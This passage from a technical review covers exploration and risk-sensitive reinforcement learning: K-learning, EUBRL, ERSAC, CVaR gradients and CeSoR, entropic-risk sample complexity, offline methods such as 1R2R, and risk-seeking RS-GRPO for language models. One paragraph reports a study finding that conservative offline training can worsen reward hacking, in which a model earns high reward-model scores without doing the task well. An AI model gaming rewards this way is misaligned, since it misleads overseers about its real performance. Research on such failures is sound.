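O'Donoghue compared K-learning with Thompson sampling on a ten-armed bandit over 100,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. When the prior was correct, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed by K-learning and then UCB, a standard method that adds a confidence margin to each arm's estimate and uses no prior. In a second test, half the arms had means centred on 0 and half on 3, but the priors were reversed. Thompson sampling did very badly, while K-learning performed about as well as UCB. Thompson sampling's performance also worsened far more than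 K-learning's when reward noise exceeded the assumed level.

DeepSea is a harder test. The agent starts at the top left of an L × L grid, moves down one row at each step, and chooses left or right. The prize is at the bottom right, and every move to the right incurs a small penalty. An agent that chooses at random would reach the prize in a 30 × 30 grid about once in a billion episodes. The table gives regret as a multiple of the lowest value in each column, averaged over only five runs.

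| Algorithm | 10 × 10 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|
| K-learning, optimised τ | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| K-learning, scheduled τ | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| Thompson sampling (PSRL) | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Confidence bounds (UCBVI) | 37.01 | 7.08 |
| Best-looking action, with 5% random moves | 31.82 | 6.12 |

Count-based methods add a bonus, such as 1/√n or 1/n, that depends only on n, the number of times the agent has tried an arm. K-learning's bonus is roughly proportional to √t/n, so it also grows with the round number t. Suppose the agent tries an arm nine times, gets unlucky results and stops. A bonus of 1/√n stays at 0.33, but K-learning's bonus for that arm rises from 0.20 in round 100 to 1.50 in round 10,000, so the agent eventually tries the arm again.

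Ma and Lee object to adding a bonus at all, because early on the agent adds it to a reward estimate that may be badly wrong. Their algorithm, EUBRL, takes a weighted average instead:

new reward = (1 − w) × estimated reward + w × uncertainty

The weight w is the agent's current uncertainty about the action divided by the largest possible uncertainty. If uncertainty is 1/√n after n tries, with a maximum of 1, the weight on the estimated reward, 1 − w, is 0 after one try, 0.5 after four and 0.9 after a hundred. For discounted problems that never end, Ma and Lee proved a regret bound that matches the best possible bound up to logarithmic factors once the agent has taken enough steps. The bound holds with high probability in each environment, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average over the prior.

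The EUBRL experiments used 1,000 steps and 500 random seeds. On Loop, a deterministic task, EUBRL earned 395, compared with 233 for an agent that planned in the average environment and had no reward for uncertainty. On Chain, it earned 3,473, compared with 3,462 for a 1/√n bonus and 3,158 for Thompson sampling. EUBRL's lead over the 1/√n bonus is smaller than its standard error of 16, so the results on these small tasks show that some reward for uncertainty helps but provide little evidence about which form is best. The comparison did not include K-learning.

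EUBRL can fail when the prior is confidently wrong. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which the agent starts out nearly certain that the wrong arm is better. Because its measured uncertainty is tiny, it has almost no incentive to explore, and with high probability it keeps choosing the wrong arm indefinitely.

### Learning the risk parameter

K-learning needs a table of states and a model of the environment. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, adapted it to neural networks as a game between two players. One player chooses the policy π to maximise the optimistic value, and the other chooses τ to minimise it:

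max over π, min over τ of { average total of [ r + σ²/(2τ) + τ × entropy of π ] }

Here σ² is the agent's current uncertainty about the state and action, so it shrinks with data. Raising τ reduces the uncertainty bonus but increases the entropy term. The two balance when

τ² = average σ² / (2 × average entropy)

Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, so its entropy is 0.69. With σ² = 1, τ is 0.85 and the bonus is 0.59. If σ² falls to 0.01, τ falls to 0.085 and the bonus to 0.059. β therefore rises tenfold while the bonus falls tenfold, as in the bandit schedule. Here, though, nobody has to specify the schedule in advance.

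Although the players have opposite goals, they both reduce regret. The regret of an episode is at most the policy's distance from the best optimistic policy, which the first player shrinks, plus the amount of optimism, which the second player shrinks. This guarantee requires solving the game exactly. The practical algorithm, ERSAC, takes small gradient steps for both players and has no known regret bound.

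To estimate σ², ERSAC trains ten networks to predict the reward and measures how much they disagree. On DeepSea, an ordinary policy-gradient agent of the same design solved grids up to depth 14 or so within 100,000 episodes. With an added bonus of fixed, tuned weight, it reached a depth of about 50, and so did Bootstrapped DQN, a neural-network approximation of Thompson sampling. ERSAC solved grids up to depth 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew with the square of the depth instead of exponentially. At depth 250, it reached the goal in 99 of 100 runs within a million episodes.

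When the agent also learned from stored past experience, it needed about a quarter as much data. The stored rewards had to include added noise, because otherwise the networks trained repeatedly on the same data and their estimates converged too soon. This version was slightly less reliable, reaching the goal in 93 of 100 runs at a depth of 100, compared with 99 without stored experience.

DeepSea is designed to test exploration, so large gains there are expected. The gain was smaller on 57 Atari games. ERSAC matched the ordinary agent's best median score in about 1.8 times fewer frames, and it performed better on four of seven games known for hard exploration.

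An experiment on DeepSea compared fixed and learned values of τ, which bears directly on the choice between a fixed and an adjustable β. The best fixed τ did as well as a learned one, but small deviations from it could make the agent much less reliable. The agent that learned τ worked from a wide range of starting values.

### Optimism about the wrong kind of uncertainty

Suppose now that the bridge is random, and each crossing returns 10 with a known probability of 0.4. An agent that applies β = 0.1 to individual returns also values this bridge at 5.23. It keeps crossing because each trip teaches it nothing and leaves the randomness unchanged. Over 100 trips, it loses 100 compared with taking the road.

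This mistake can be unintentional. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns, usually as a list of quantiles. The spread of that distribution is a convenient measure of uncertainty, but during training it reflects both what the network has not yet learned and the environment's randomness.

Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, built a ten-armed bandit to show the problem. They drew the arms' mean rewards from a standard normal distribution, then gave the best arm a standard deviation of 1 and every other arm a standard deviation of 5. An agent that adds the estimated standard deviation to the mean keeps choosing the noisy arms. If the bonus is exactly one standard deviation, the best arm's mean has to be more than 4 above a noisy arm's for the agent to prefer it,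 but the highest of the ten means averages only about 1.5.

Their remedy multiplies the bonus by c√(log t / t), which shrinks at the rate at which uncertainty from limited data should fall. They also compute the bonus from only the upper half of the distribution, so that the chance of very bad returns does not increase it. On 49 Atari games, with three runs each, the method improved cumulative reward by an average of 483% over the same network with ordinary random exploration. A very large gain on Venture makes that average overstate the typical benefit, though the median score rose too. With a constant multiplier, performance on Venture was much worse.

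*Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) kept this decaying bonus and improved the variance estimate that the bonus is based on, which made exploration more efficient on three Atari games. However, a more accurate variance estimate still includes the environment's randomness.

Decay also reduces the bonus for every action at the same rate, whether or not the agent has tried it. *Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han et al., 2023) tested this on a chain of five states. The reward at the left end is about 10. The reward at the right end is about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, so its mean is only 9. The agent with the decaying bonus kept going right, and after 20,000 steps it still had too little experience of the left end to estimate it well.

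Cho and colleagues conclude that decay does not solve the underlying problem, but with their setting of c = 50, the bonus may have decayed too slowly for this task. The printed formula still gives a multiplier of 1.1 at step 20,000. After discounting, returns from the right end have a standard deviation of 3.2, while the mean returns from the two ends differ by only 0.8.

Cho and colleagues instead randomise the agent's attitude to risk. At each step, the agent draws random weights for the quantiles and picks the action with the highest weighted average, so it is sometimes cautious and sometimes risk-seeking. The weights become more equal over time, and Cho and colleagues proved that if this happens fast enough, the agent's values converge to those of the risk-neutral optimum. Even a crude version, which multiplies Mavrin and colleagues' bonus by a random number that is equally likely to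 be negative or positive, found the better end of the chain.

On 55 Atari games, the randomised agent's mean score was 1,121% of a human's, compared with 559% for the same network with ordinary random exploration. The medians were much closer, at 124% and 118%, so a few games account for most of the gain. When the games sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, the randomised agent's median was 123%, compared with 93% for ordinary exploration. This second result is better evidence for the method, because the method should handle added randomness well.

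Neither remedy separates the two kinds of uncertainty. ERSAC's ensemble comes closer, because networks trained on enough data give similar estimates of the mean reward even when individual rewards are noisy.

### Setting exploration and risk separately

A designer may want an agent that explores boldly but acts cautiously once it knows the probabilities. The composite measures described earlier allow this in principle, with a positive β across environments and a negative β within each environment.

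Several algorithms treat the two attitudes separately. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) studies agents that maximise the entropic value of the return. Even when β is positive, its algorithm adds a separate form of optimism, because preferring random returns does not by itself make the agent explore what it does not know. The algorithm moves a small amount of probability from the worst returns to the best possible one. Moving 0.1, for example, raises a bridge's estimated chance of returning 10 from 0.6 to 0.7.

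*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) combines the same kind of optimism with a cautious goal. Its agent plans optimistically within a set of plausible transition probabilities, but it maximises a quantile of the return. A plain quantile can jump when the estimates change slightly, as the bridge's value at risk jumps from 0 to 10 at α = 0.4. The algorithm therefore averages over nearby lower quantiles, which makes planning more stable while the agent is still learning.

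An agent's attitude to risk can also change after training. Mavrin and colleagues trained a simulated car with their optimistic bonus, then had it choose actions by the tenth percentile of its predicted returns instead of the mean. Over 1,000 test episodes, this change increased the distance driven between wrong-lane incidents from 1.35 km to 4.55 km, and between collisions with pedestrians from 16 km to 52 km. The car hit other cars about twice as often, but with less than half the average impact.

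*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the risk level at every step according to how unfamiliar the situation looks to the agent. In several simulated locomotion tasks, this cut failure rates by up to a factor of seven compared with agents with a fixed risk level or none.

Moderate pessimism can also improve exploration, as *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) found in six simulated safety tasks. The pessimistic agents gave extra weight to episodes that had gone badly, so they kept learning from what they did badly. They also behaved more safely and earned more reward, without any explicit limit on unsafe behaviour.

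## What risk aversion does to learning

An agent with β below about −0.081 avoids the unknown bridge on a single trip. Over many trips, the same risk aversion can keep it from ever learning whether the bridge works.

### When a trial never pays

Suppose the agent makes N trips and applies exponential utility to its total return. It can take the road every time, for a total of 5N. Or it can cross the unknown bridge once, then keep crossing in environment A and go back to the road in B. Compared with the road, this plan gains 5N with probability 0.6 and loses 5 with probability 0.4. An agent with a negative β prefers it if

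0.6 exp(5Nβ) + 0.4 exp(−5β) < 1

At β = −0.1, the left side is 1.02 for one trip and 0.88 for two, so two trips are enough to make the agent try the bridge. As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second does not change. If β is below −ln(2.5)/5, or about −0.183, the second term alone exceeds 1, and no number of trips is enough.

This happens because exponential utility has an upper limit when β is negative. With β = −0.2 and utility measured from the road's total, no gain can add more than 1/0.2 = 5 units of utility, while a loss of 5 subtracts (e − 1)/0.2 = 8.6 units. A 60% chance of a gain therefore adds at most 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 units to expected utility, and a 40% chance of losing 5 subtracts 0.4 × 8.6 = 3.4. With 1,000 trips ahead, this agent turns down a 60% chance of gaining 5,000 to avoid a 40% chance of losing 5.

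CVaR of the total return can have the same effect. At α = 0.5, the trial is worthwhile only if there are at least five trips. At α = 0.4 or below, it is never worthwhile, because the worst fraction α of outcomes contains only the loss.

The outcome is different if the agent applies the utility to each trip separately and adds up the results. The gain in A then recurs on every trip, while the loss in B happens only once. The trial is worthwhile if

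N > (2/3) exp(5|β|)

and some N always satisfies this.

| β | Trips needed, utility of the total | Trips needed, sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.18 | 5 | 2 |
| −0.20 | never | 2 |
| −0.50 | never | 9 |
| −1.00 | never | 99 |

Adding utilities makes sense for a taxi that carries a different passenger on each trip, but applying one utility to the total makes more sense for a trader whose gains and losses all go into one account.

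Both agents in the table plan ahead. An agent that considers only the current trip never tries the bridge if its β is below −0.081, and loses 298 on average over 100 trips as a result.

### Blindness to success

An agent can also fail to learn a good cautious policy that it has already found by chance. The usual policy gradient for CVaR runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α and adjusts the policy to improve on those. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved that this can halt learning, a problem they call "blindness to success".

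Suppose an untrained agent gets lost on nine trips out of ten, for a return of 0, and finds the road on the tenth. A CVaR policy gradient algorithm with α = 0.05 discards the successful trips and uses only the worst 5%, which all return 0. It weights each of these trips by R − q, where R is the trip's return and q is the 5th-percentile return. Both are 0, so the gradient is zero. The policy stays the same, and the next batch of trips looks much like the last one.

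Only an unusually lucky batch can break the deadlock. Suppose a share w of episodes, larger than α, all have the same lowest return. The probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2M(w − α)²)

where M is the number of episodes per batch. With M = 400, w = 0.25 and α = 0.05, this is about one in 80 million for a million steps, and larger batches make it smaller still. Entropic risk does not cause an exact standstill of this kind, because every return keeps some weight.

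Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short route passes a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random penalty averaging 32 points. On this route, the guard therefore deducts only 6.4 points per episode on average, so the short route has the higher average return, but the long route has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

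The standard CVaR gradient soon learned to avoid the guard. By about the 15th batch, up to half of its episodes reached the target by the long route. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm learned nothing from them. Its final policy avoided the guard but never reached the target, for a constant return of −32. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy did not help, because that policy already favoured the short route.

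Their remedy, CeSoR, starts close to risk-neutral and becomes cautious gradually. At training step m out of a total of m_max, it uses the risk level

max{ α, 1 − (1 − α)m/(0.8 m_max) }

In a run of 250 steps with a target of 0.05, the level is 1 at the start, 0.525 at step 100 and 0.05 from step 200 onwards. The algorithm therefore learns from nearly all episodes early on, including the successful ones.

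The schedule was not enough by itself, because the agent learned to prefer the short route while it was nearly risk-neutral and had stopped trying the long one by the time the risk level had fallen. CeSoR therefore also changes the training conditions. After each batch, it makes the conditions that produced the worst returns more common, here by raising the guard's frequency and fee. It still draws 20% of episodes from the original conditions to detect whether other conditions become dangerous.

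CeSoR also reweights episodes to correct for the altered conditions. An exact correction would cancel the effect of the extra guards on average, so the added caution probably comes from less noisy gradients and from limiting the weights to between 1/5 and 5.

| Agent in the maze | Average return | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
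| CVaR with learned return distributions | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR lowered the average return by 2 points and raised the worst 5% of returns by 56. The maze suits the method well, but CeSoR also did better on two other tasks, both with α = 0.01. In a driving game, it cut the CVaR cost by 28%, while the standard CVaR gradient did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR. In a task where the agent rents servers to handle user requests, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% below that of the risk-neutral agent and 17% below that of the standard CVaR gradient. The standard method kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR usually kept five and added more when demand surged, and its average cost was only 7% above the risk-neutral agent's.

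Like the task-level method that samples harder tasks, CeSoR needs a simulator or some other control over the training conditions.

### The cost in samples

Even with a good optimiser, a cautious agent may need far more data than a risk-neutral one. For example, suppose a policy returns 20 on almost every episode and 0 on the rest. At β = −0.5, a normal episode contributes exp(−10), or 0.000045, to the average of exp(βR), while a failure contributes 1. A failure rate of one in 22,000 therefore contributes as much to that average as all the normal episodes together. It lowers the entropic value from 20 to 18.6, but the mean by only 0.0009.

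On average, the agent sees one such failure in about 22,000 episodes. After 1,000 episodes, there is a 96% chance that it has seen none, in which case the policy looks perfectly safe. Estimating the entropic value with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million episodes, compared with two for the mean.

More generally, the number of samples depends on the relative variance

Var[exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)]²

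which can grow exponentially with |β| times the range of returns. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, interpret this ratio as a distance between two distributions of episodes. The agent samples from the real one, but its objective depends on one that reweights each episode by exp(βR). A positive β has the same problem, with rare successes in place of rare failures.

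Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, gave the first regret bounds for entropic risk. They measured regret in entropic value instead of average return. Let an episode have H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let S and A be the numbers of states and actions. After K episodes, or T = KH steps, the regret of their value-iteration algorithm is at most of the order of

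[(exp(3|β|H²) − 1)/(|β|H²)] × √(H³S²AT)

apart from logarithms. They also proved that for large enough K and H, every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

[(exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|] × √(T log T)

on some problem. The exponential factor is not a matter of units, because entropic values always lie between 0 and H, like the returns themselves.

Fei and colleagues call their algorithms nearly optimal, which seems overstated. With |β| = 0.1 and H = 10, the first factor is about a trillion in the upper bound and 6.5 in the lower bound. Most of this gap came from the analysis and the exploration bonus. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) works directly with exp(βQ) and uses a bonus that also shrinks towards the end of each episode. This replaces the upper bound's first factor with (exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H), or 1.7 in the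 same example, and leaves the square root unchanged.

Essakine and Vernade study an agent that explores for as long as it needs to, then stops and outputs one policy. The policy's entropic value must be within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let G be the largest return that any episode can produce, and let x = |β|G. For small ε, the number of episodes required in the worst case is of the order of

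[SAH/(β²ε²)] × (eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 2) × log(1/δ)

Their algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, which settles the growth rate to within those factors. The best earlier guarantee grew like exp(2|β|H). At |β|H = 10, exp(2|β|H) is nearly 500 million, while exp(|β|H) is about 22,000. A version of the algorithm that never stops has regret whose main term grows like exp(|β|H/2) when G is close to H, which matches the exponent in the 2020 lower bound.

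As β approaches zero, the formula gives the risk-neutral rate. Dividing one by the other shows how much the risk attitude costs.

| \|β\| × largest return | Episodes needed, relative to risk-neutral |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 times |
| 5 | 5.9 times |
| 10 | 220 times |
| 20 | 1.2 million times |

Mild risk aversion therefore adds little to the amount of data an agent needs, while strong risk aversion over long episodes can require more data than it can feasibly collect. These are worst-case figures. In the hard problems behind the lower bound for negative β, failures have a probability of about exp(−|β|H), which is small enough for the agent to miss them but large enough for them to affect the risk-averse objective. An environment without such failures can be much easier to learn.

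Bahrami and colleagues found a similar rate for nested entropic risk when the agent has a fixed dataset. With x = |β|/(1 − γ), the number of samples required in the worst case is at least of the order of

[SC/((1 − γ)β²ε²)] × (eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 2)

C measures how badly the data cover the states and actions that the best policy uses, and it is infinite if the data omit any of them. For small ε, the algorithm's upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)d), ignoring logarithms, where d is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in its least-visited state. At |β| = 0.1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the lower bound by about 200,000, compared with 1,000 for a risk-neutral agent.

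### When mistakes are irreversible

The argument for trying the bridge depended on the agent being able to go back to the road after a failure. Suppose instead that crossing in environment B wrecks the vehicle and ends all later trips. A risk-neutral agent with 100 trips ahead crosses immediately, which gives it an average total of 600 but a 40% chance of getting nothing.

An agent with β = −0.01 takes the road for 96 trips and crosses only on the last four, when a wreck would lose it 20. Its total is 520 without a wreck and 480 with one, for an average of 504. A longer future made the trial more attractive when mistakes were reversible, but here it gives the agent more to lose, so the cautious agent waits until few trips remain.

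Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. Doctors may learn from a patient who reacts badly, but the patient is still harmed. Rigter suggests it might be better to let patients choose according to their own attitude to risk.

### Learning from fixed data

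Caution has another advantage in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent cannot add to its fixed dataset. Avoiding an unfamiliar action loses no information, because the agent could not have learned from the result anyway. Optimism is dangerous in this setting because a planner tends to pick options it overestimates, which leads it to actions that the data do not cover.

Most offline algorithms counter this with explicit pessimism, such as a penalty on poorly covered actions. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use risk aversion instead. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of neural-network models on the data and simulates episodes with them. At each simulated step, it does the following:

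1. It draws several possible next states from the ensemble.
2. It raises the probabilities of the low-value states, as a nested risk measure such as CVaR requires.
3. It draws the next state from the altered probabilities and trains the policy on the result.

Where data are scarce, the models disagree, so the possible next states vary widely and the policy learns to stay away. To see how much this matters, suppose each model's prediction has a standard deviation of σ_A and the models' means differ with a standard deviation of σ_E. If the value of a state changes by k per unit, CVaR at α = 0.1 subtracts

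1.755 × |k| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

from the average. With σ_A = 1 and k = 1, the deduction is 1.8 where the models agree and 5.5 where σ_E = 3.

On a set of deterministic robot tasks, removing the risk aversion made training diverge on several datasets. On one dataset for a hopping robot, removing it lowered the score from 92.9 to 55.3. The table shows results for two stochastic environments, averaged over five runs. In the first, the agent exchanges currency before a deadline, and in the second it chooses doses of HIV drugs.

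| Method | Currency: average | Currency: worst tenth | HIV: average | HIV: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| Without risk aversion | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| With a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| Pessimistic model, risk-neutral (RAMBO) | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| Value penalty plus CVaR (CODAC) | 74.0 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 26.7 |

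In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the worst-tenth score and lowered the average score by a fifth. A single model did almost as well as the ensemble, so most of the benefit there came from caution about the random exchange rate rather than about missing data. In the HIV task, risk aversion raised both scores, but results without it varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. The pessimistic model did about as well as 1R2R on that task.

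1R2R was weaker on datasets that mix mediocre and expert behaviour. In one noisy walking task with such data, it scored 10.8 on the worst tenth, while a simpler method that stays close to the recorded actions scored 60.2. Rigter and colleagues also tuned every method by testing it in the real environment, which a designer with only a fixed dataset could not do.

Risk aversion can replace explicit pessimism only if the risk measure accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Bahrami and colleagues apply entropic risk to a single model built from observed frequencies. If an action has been tried once and succeeded, the model gives success a probability of 1, so the risk measure adds no penalty. Their algorithm therefore needs a separate penalty for uncertainty, which is large for untried actions and shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n observations.

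### Collecting data and judging the policy

The agent that collects the data can have a different risk attitude from the final policy. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a machine that wears out over ten states. A cautious operator replaces the machine early, so the records contain little about badly worn machines, and more data from the same operator would not fill that gap. A risk-seeking operator keeps the machine running and records what happens as it wears out.

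The final policy then has to handle whatever is missing from the collector's data. A common method trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. This can make the policy too cautious, because it can combine worst cases that could not occur together. Chenreddy and Delage instead take the worst case over a set of joint estimates, which can avoid this problem. They report that their method is more robust than ensemble methods on data from collectors with different risk attitudes.

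If training mistakes are harmless, as in a simulator, the data-collecting policy can explore freely even when the final policy must be very cautious. An agent with β = −0.2 never tries the bridge if the trial counts towards its total, but if the trial doesn't count, it can cross once, learn which environment it is in, and then choose the better route without risk. Essakine and Vernade's algorithm similarly explores optimistically even when β is negative, and only its final policy has to meet the cautious standard.

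When learning continues in the real environment after offline training, the designer has to decide how much of the pessimism to keep. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a fixed penalty by treating optimism and pessimism as separate objectives. Its algorithm, HiP3, produces a set of policies that balance the two differently.

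*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first train offline on fixed data and then continue learning online from a reward model's scores. It found that more conservative offline training, which keeps the policy closer to its reference model, can make reward hacking worse, meaning that the model earns high scores without doing the task well. Designers usually assume that such training will make the policy behave more safely online. The problem occurs when online learning leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable.

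## Risk-seeking objectives in training language models

Developers train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems partly by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its scores on that problem are

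pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@32. A model that solves every problem 40% of the time scores 40% on pass@1 but almost 100% on pass@32.

Standard training often raises pass@1 but narrows the range of answers, so pass@k stalls or drops below its value before training. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by maximising entropic risk with a positive β.

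In this setting, the problem and the checker are fixed, and the reward varies only because the model samples its answers at random. There is no belief over environments, but as in the earlier sections, a curved utility function changes which outcomes the agent learns from. Unlike exploration driven by epistemic uncertainty, the objective gives no bonus to answers the model has not tried.

### A different weight for each answer

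Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and r(y) its reward. For one problem, the objective is (1/β) log E[exp(βr)]. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), its gradient is

(1/β) E[ exp(βr(y)) ∇log π(y) ] / E[exp(βr)]

The average of ∇log π(y) is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting 1/β from every answer's weight therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes its estimates less noisy. The resulting weight is the answer's advantage:

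A(y) = (1/β) ( exp(βr(y)) / E[exp(βr)] − 1 )

In practice, the average over the sampled answers replaces the expectation. As β approaches zero, A(y) becomes the reward minus the average reward. This is the advantage in the standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), except that Jiang and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation. Their method, RS-GRPO, differs from GRPO only in how it computes the advantage.

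Suppose β = 2 and one of 16 answers is correct. The average of exp(2r) is (7.39 + 15)/16 = 1.40, so the correct answer gets a weight of (7.39/1.40 − 1)/2 = 2.14, compared with 0.94 under GRPO. If 15 answers are correct, the one wrong answer gets −0.43 instead of −0.94.

| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO: correct / wrong | β = 2: correct / wrong | β = 8: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 / −0.06 | 2.14 / −0.14 | 1.87 / −0.12 |
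| 4 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.92 / −0.31 | 0.37 / −0.12 |
| 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.38 / −0.38 | 0.12 / −0.12 |
| 15 | 0.06 / −0.94 | 0.03 / −0.43 | 0.01 / −0.12 |

Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, proved that when rewards are 0 or 1, the new advantage is the GRPO advantage multiplied by

c(p) = (e^β − 1) / ( β(1 − p + pe^β) )

where p is the share of correct answers. Setting c(p) = 1 gives p = 1/β − 1/(e^β − 1). At β = 2, a problem therefore counts for more than under GRPO if the model solves it less than 34% of the time, and for less otherwise. At β = 8, the dividing line is about 12%.

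Training thus focuses more on hard problems, but it still depends on the model finding a correct answer by chance. If all 16 answers are wrong, every weight is zero regardless of β. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets at least one correct answer in only 1.6% of batches of 16.

### Escaping a mediocre solution

Jiang and colleagues first tested the objective on a bandit with 100 arms and fixed rewards. The best arm had a reward of 1.0, and a separate, lower peak had a reward of 0.6. The policy started concentrated on the 0.6 arm, much as a pretrained model favours certain kinds of answer. Policies with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, while those with β of 4 or more reached 1.0.

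A smaller example shows why. Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 1 and is picked with probability 0.01, a decent arm gives 0.6 and is picked with probability 0.9, and a third arm gives nothing. The average reward is 0.55, so the decent arm is slightly better than average. Because the agent picks it so often, a standard update raises its probability and lowers that of both other arms, including the best one. The table gives the change in the best arm's probability after one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1.

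| β | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the best arm's probability | −3.1% | −1.2% | +0.3% | +4.0% | +9.1% | +3.7% |

Jiang and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. When there are at least three different reward levels, the standard update lowers the best action's probability for some starting policies. The risk-seeking update always raises that probability if β is large enough, but beyond some point a larger β makes the improvement smaller. This happens because the advantage includes a factor of 1/β, while exp(βr)/E[exp(βr)] cannot exceed 1 divided by the best action's probability.

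### Results on mathematics problems

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. For two of the models, they also compared RS-GRPO with three methods that train for pass@k directly, from Mahdavi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). The table shows average scores in per cent after training on the deepmath103k dataset, with β = 2 for RS-GRPO and k = 4 for the pass@k methods.

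| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: pass@1 | pass@32 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.7 | 30.5 | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| RS-GRPO | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| *Pass@K Policy Optimization* | 16.7 | 36.6 | – | – |

On the 7B model, RS-GRPO improved on GRPO in both scores, but two of the direct methods had a higher pass@32 than RS-GRPO, so its advantage over them is a better balance between the two scores. The differences are uncertain because five of the six test sets contain only 30 or 40 problems and the table does not show how much results varied between training runs.

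On the five smaller test sets, 8% of problems went from never solved with GRPO to solved in up to 40% of attempts with RS-GRPO, while 3% went the other way. RS-GRPO also occasionally failed on 3% of problems that GRPO always solved, and the reverse was true for 1%. These shifts help explain why pass@1 rose less than pass@32.

In tests with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, several models scored lower after GRPO than before it once the number of attempts, k, exceeded 256. RS-GRPO improved on the base model for three of the five models, but for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base still scored higher at large k. On MATH500, Llama's pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting one. The tests at large k used β = 8, so their trained models differ from those in the table.

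Standard training sometimes outperforms the base model. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 19.2% to 42.6% and its pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. However, the lead over the base model shrank from 23 points at k = 1 to 7 points at k = 32, the largest k tested.

### Training for pass@k directly

For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the pass@k gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the pass@1 gradient. At k = 8, this factor is 280,000 times larger for a problem the model solves 10% of the time than for one it solves 85% of the time. With RS-GRPO at β = 2, the ratio is only 3.9, and no β can raise it above 8.5.

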